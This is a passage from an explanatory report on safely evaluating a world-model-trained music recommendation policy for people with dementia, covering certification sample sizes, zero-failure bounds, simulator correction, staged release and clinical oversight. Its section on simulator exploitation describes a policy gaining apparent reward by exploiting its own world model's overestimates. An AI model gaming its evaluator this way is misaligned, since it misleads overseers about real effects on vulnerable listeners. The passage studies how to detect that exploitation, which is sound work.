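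| Share of answers that must stay within the limit | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 10 | Largest weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 3,600 | 8,600 |
| 99% | 8,600 | 16,700 | 50,300 |

These are single decisions, but weights multiply across a session, so a largest weight of 5 per song becomes 3,125 over five songs. If the same scaling held, certifying that 99% of sessions stay within an arousal limit would take more than five million sessions, and LUCID has 8,784. A world model is attractive because it avoids this multiplication, but it relies on its own predictions for sessions that never happened.

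The number of records needed also depends on what the logs include. In the 95% case, it rose from 1,900 to 26,700 when one standard method received the choices behind acceptable outcomes but not those behind failures. A music service should therefore keep the song list for every session that ended badly, including those someone stopped early.

Failing to get a certificate is what Bourigault and Bourigault call an inconclusive result, and it doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. But when the policy affects a group that can't report distress, an inconclusive result seems a good reason to keep the old policy until there is more evidence.

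### When the policy and the test share a world model

Testing AMRS's policy in the world model that trained it can hide simulator exploitation, because choosing the highest of many predictions tends to select overestimates. Suppose 1,000 songs all have the same true effect on valence, and the world model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The song with the highest prediction will appear to raise valence by about 0.16 more than the average song. A test in the same world model will show the same gain, although the real difference is zero.

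If a policy's gain came from exploiting errors in one world model, it would disappear in a second model with unrelated errors. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second would still show a gain of about 0.13. A second model can therefore be used to detect simulator exploitation only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

AMRS's preference training includes this kind of selection, because the preferred song in each pair is the candidate with the highest predicted utility. If an overestimate put that song first, the policy is still trained to prefer it. The KL penalty limits how far such errors can move the policy but doesn't identify them.

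In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues use the engineering term *common-mode failure* for components failing together because they share data or internal representations. Developers can reduce this overlap in several ways, but none removes it entirely.

An ensemble is the easiest to build. The world models from Chan and colleagues' ten data splits could form one. If they disagree about a song, the prediction is doubtful. But they may also agree because they learned the same mistake, since any two share about 80% of their training users and all ten learned from one production policy.

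It is better to test the policy in a separate model from the one it was trained against. Developers could divide the users in half, train the policy with a model of one half, and test it with a model of the other, but each model would then have only about 2,660 mood reports. They could also describe the songs differently in the two models. Chan and colleagues already trained a version that describes songs with CLaMP 3 instead of MERT, and it explained 39.6% of the variation in arousal, compared with 37.9% for the deployed version. Running the finished policy in that version would be an easy first check, since the policy never trained against it.

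Neither change would remove errors that come from the logs, such as crediting slow piano music for calm that was due to bedtime. Correcting those errors requires sessions in which the app chooses at random between suitable songs, perhaps with wellness users who agree to take part and can skip songs.

Pessimism means acting on a worse prediction than the average one. Suppose five world models predict that a session will raise arousal by 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.31. The average is 0.13, which is below the limit of 0.20, but a pessimistic tester uses 0.31 and investigates. Pessimism causes more false alarms. During training, it can also push a policy towards songs that are already popular, as happened with the KuaiRec videos. It gives no protection if all five models underestimate the rise.

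### What it means to find no failures

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent sessions and none fails. If the true failure rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 sessions run without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 such sessions, the bound falls to about 0.1%. Both bounds apply only to the population the sessions came from.

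The sessions also have to be independent. AMRS's roughly 470 ordinary rollouts would give a limit of 0.6%, but if one person's rollouts tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to the 3.2% given by counting its roughly 94 users instead. The limit is also higher for small groups. If 5% of the histories represent people with severe dementia, 1,000 histories include only 50 from that group, and its limit is 6%.

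The rule doesn't apply to a targeted search. Adaptive stress testing chooses sessions because they look dangerous, so finding no failures is stronger evidence about the worst cases than a random sample would be, but it doesn't give a failure rate. It may also mean the search was poor. If developers changed the policy after seeing earlier failures, they need new histories before they can use the rule again.

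Even a perfect sample of simulated sessions leaves the gap between the simulator and reality. For five songs and an error of 0.05 per response, the real failure rate could be as high as

$$\frac{3}{n} + \big(1-0.95^5\big) \approx \frac{3}{n} + 0.23$$

The limit is about 26% with 94 independent sessions and still about 23% with a million, because running more sessions doesn't make the world model more accurate.

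### Harms and changes outside the model

AMRS's world model has no output for grief when a song reminds a resident of her dead husband, for confusion about where the music is coming from, or for refusing dinner an hour later. Some of these might lower valence, but the developers would see only the lower number. A session could also score well and still keep someone awake that night.

Developers can add an outcome to the model once someone has recorded it often enough, so a care home could log sleep, refused meals and falls. But this works only for harms that people already think to look for. Experienced carers and families may recognise others, so they should review some simulated sessions and watch some real ones without a checklist.

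Listeners also change after the logs end. Dementia progresses, and a song that was comforting in spring may be unfamiliar by winter. A new policy can also change listeners' tastes, because someone who hears the same ten songs for months may come to dislike them. A five-song rollout is too short to show this. Chan and colleagues plan to keep retraining the world model as new sessions arrive, which would let it follow such changes, but only after they have affected real listeners.

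### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Simulated and real trials can support each other. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, start with a small number of paired trials, in which a robot attempts the same task in reality and in simulation. They use the pairs to measure the simulator's bias and then correct the result of many further simulations:

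$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{all simulations}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction from the pairs}}$$

Here $Y_i$ is a real score, $f_i$ is the simulated score for the same set-up, $n$ is the number of pairs and $N$ is the number of extra simulations. Suppose the simulated scores average 0.80 across all simulations. In the pairs, the simulated scores average 0.78 and the real scores average 0.70. The correction is −0.08, so the estimate is 0.72. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, provided the pairs are a random sample.

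The researchers tested two robot policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. They compared the width of the resulting 90% confidence intervals with the width that real trials alone would give.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between paired real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, tried on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
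| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

The savings are modest and stop growing after a few hundred extra simulations, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely anyone can measure the bias. In the last row, leaving out one difficult position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict, and the simulator then added nothing to the real trials.

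LUCID could use the method to estimate average mood. It would pair each real session under the new policy with a simulated one that starts from the same history. If the world model kept its 37.9% accuracy for arousal, the correction would have about 62% of the variance of the reports, so LUCID might need up to 38% fewer real sessions. This is a best case because the accuracy was measured on the old policy's choices. Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator and left learned video models to future work.

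Correcting the simulator with real sessions helps less for rare harms. A tester could score a session 1 if arousal rises by more than 0.30 and 0 otherwise, so that the average score is the rate of such rises. But 60 real sessions might contain none, which would leave the tester almost no data for correcting the simulator's rate.

### A simulator that a regulator accepted

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of systems that adjust insulin automatically. This decision is the clearest precedent for replacing part of a safety test with simulated patients.

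The simulator consists of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, and its 300 virtual patients are adults, adolescents and children with different bodies. Researchers could check each part against measurements, including those from studies that used tracers to follow glucose after a meal. A sensor can track the outcome, blood glucose, through the day. Developers of a new insulin controller didn't build the simulator from their own controller's logs, so the test was fairly independent of the controller.

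AMRS's world model has none of these advantages. No accepted equations describe how a song changes mood, the outcome is a self-report at the end of a session, and many of the most vulnerable listeners can't give one. The logs also come from the policy that the new policy would replace.

The regulator's decision was also narrow. It let the simulator replace animal trials but still required human trials. Although the simulator had a sound physiological basis, its developers later had to correct how it represents very low blood sugar, the most immediate danger of too much insulin.

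### Releasing a policy in stages

A staged release exposes few people at first and expands only if the results are acceptable. At YouTube Music, a simulated forecast led to a live experiment and then a launch. A service with vulnerable listeners needs more steps:

1. Run the new policy silently on real histories. It picks songs, but listeners still hear the old policy's choices.
2. Offer it to wellness users who can skip songs, and assign them at random to the new or old policy.
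3. Try it in supervised sessions with clinical listeners, with someone present who can stop the music.
4. Expand gradually, and keep some listeners on the old policy for comparison.

The silent stage is safe, and it lets developers measure how many different songs the policy picks for real people, how often a guardrail blocks its first choice, and how often no song passes. These measurements don't depend on the world model being right about listeners, unless the guardrail uses the model's predictions. The silent stage can't show how anyone would respond to the new songs, or what the policy would do after that response.

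Wellness users can reveal faults that affect most people, such as sudden jumps in volume. If none of 300 wellness users has a serious problem, the rate among similar users is probably below 1%, but that result is little evidence about the rate among people with dementia.

The supervised stage will probably be small, and even if 30 clinical listeners come to no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 10%. Each person can hear both policies on different days, in random order. This removes lasting differences between people and so makes the comparison of average mood more precise. It doesn't make rare harms easier to detect, so the guardrails and supervision should stay in place when the release expands.

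Developers should fix the size of each stage and the rule for stopping before they begin. Bourigault and Bourigault warn that a guarantee calculated for a fixed amount of data doesn't hold if someone keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. A team that looks every week and expands after the first reassuring figure will approve unsafe policies more often than its stated 5%. Statistical methods that allow for repeated checks avoid this, but they usually need more data.

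### Learning from the first real sessions

Early results can also improve the simulator. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) studied two past changes to the policy Amazon uses to decide how much stock to order. They compared a forecasting model trained on simulations of the new policy with one trained on real data from older policies. The simulation-trained model's error was 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points lower in the first case and 12.5 to 18.7 points lower in the second.

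After four weeks of real results, they began fitting a straight line relating forecasts to outcomes and using it to adjust later forecasts. At best, this cut the error from 9.4% to 6.9%, but it didn't help at every forecasting distance. A music service could adjust its mood predictions the same way once listeners have reported how they felt under the new policy.

Simulating Amazon's inventory is easier, however, because the simulator can replay real customer demand and calculate how orders and stock would have changed, assuming that ordering doesn't affect demand. In a music session, the policy's choices are supposed to change the listener's mood, so developers can't replay the mood from past data. Even at Amazon, the simulated orders, which are the policy's own choices, matched reality poorly (an R² of 0.24), although simulated sales matched closely (0.92).

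When a real session goes worse than the simulator predicted, developers also need to know which wrong prediction was responsible. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a record of a real run. At selected steps, they replace what happened with what the world model predicts, continue the run, and see how much the result changes. They then give each step a *Shapley value*, its average contribution to that change over many combinations of replaced steps.

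In one example, a policy for the video game Pong scores 21 in the world model but only 15 in a version of the game where the screen sometimes goes black. There were 15 blackouts in about 1,860 steps. Only two of them caused the lost points, and one of those came more than 50 steps before the loss. Testing every combination would be impossible, so the method divides the run in half, discards any part that makes no difference, and divides the rest again, reaching single steps after 11 rounds.

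Developers could replay a music session that left someone agitated, replacing the listener's real response to the second song with the predicted one. If the agitation disappears in the replay, they should examine the prediction error at the second song first. But the world model generates everything after that point, so its other errors can affect the result. LUCID would also need mid-session mood reports, which its logs lack. The method needs a real failure to start from, so it can only help prevent later ones.

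Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last stage. The service can track the gap between predicted and reported moods, the effective number of songs in each group, and how often the fallback plays. Staff need to regularly observe listeners who can't report their moods. If the gap grows, the listeners may have changed or the policy may have moved beyond its data, and either is a reason to pause expansion and test again.

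The clinical oversight that Chan and colleagues call for should include someone outside the product team with the authority to stop a session or the whole release without first showing that the world model was wrong. A carer who sees a resident become frightened has better evidence about that resident than any number of simulated sessions could provide.
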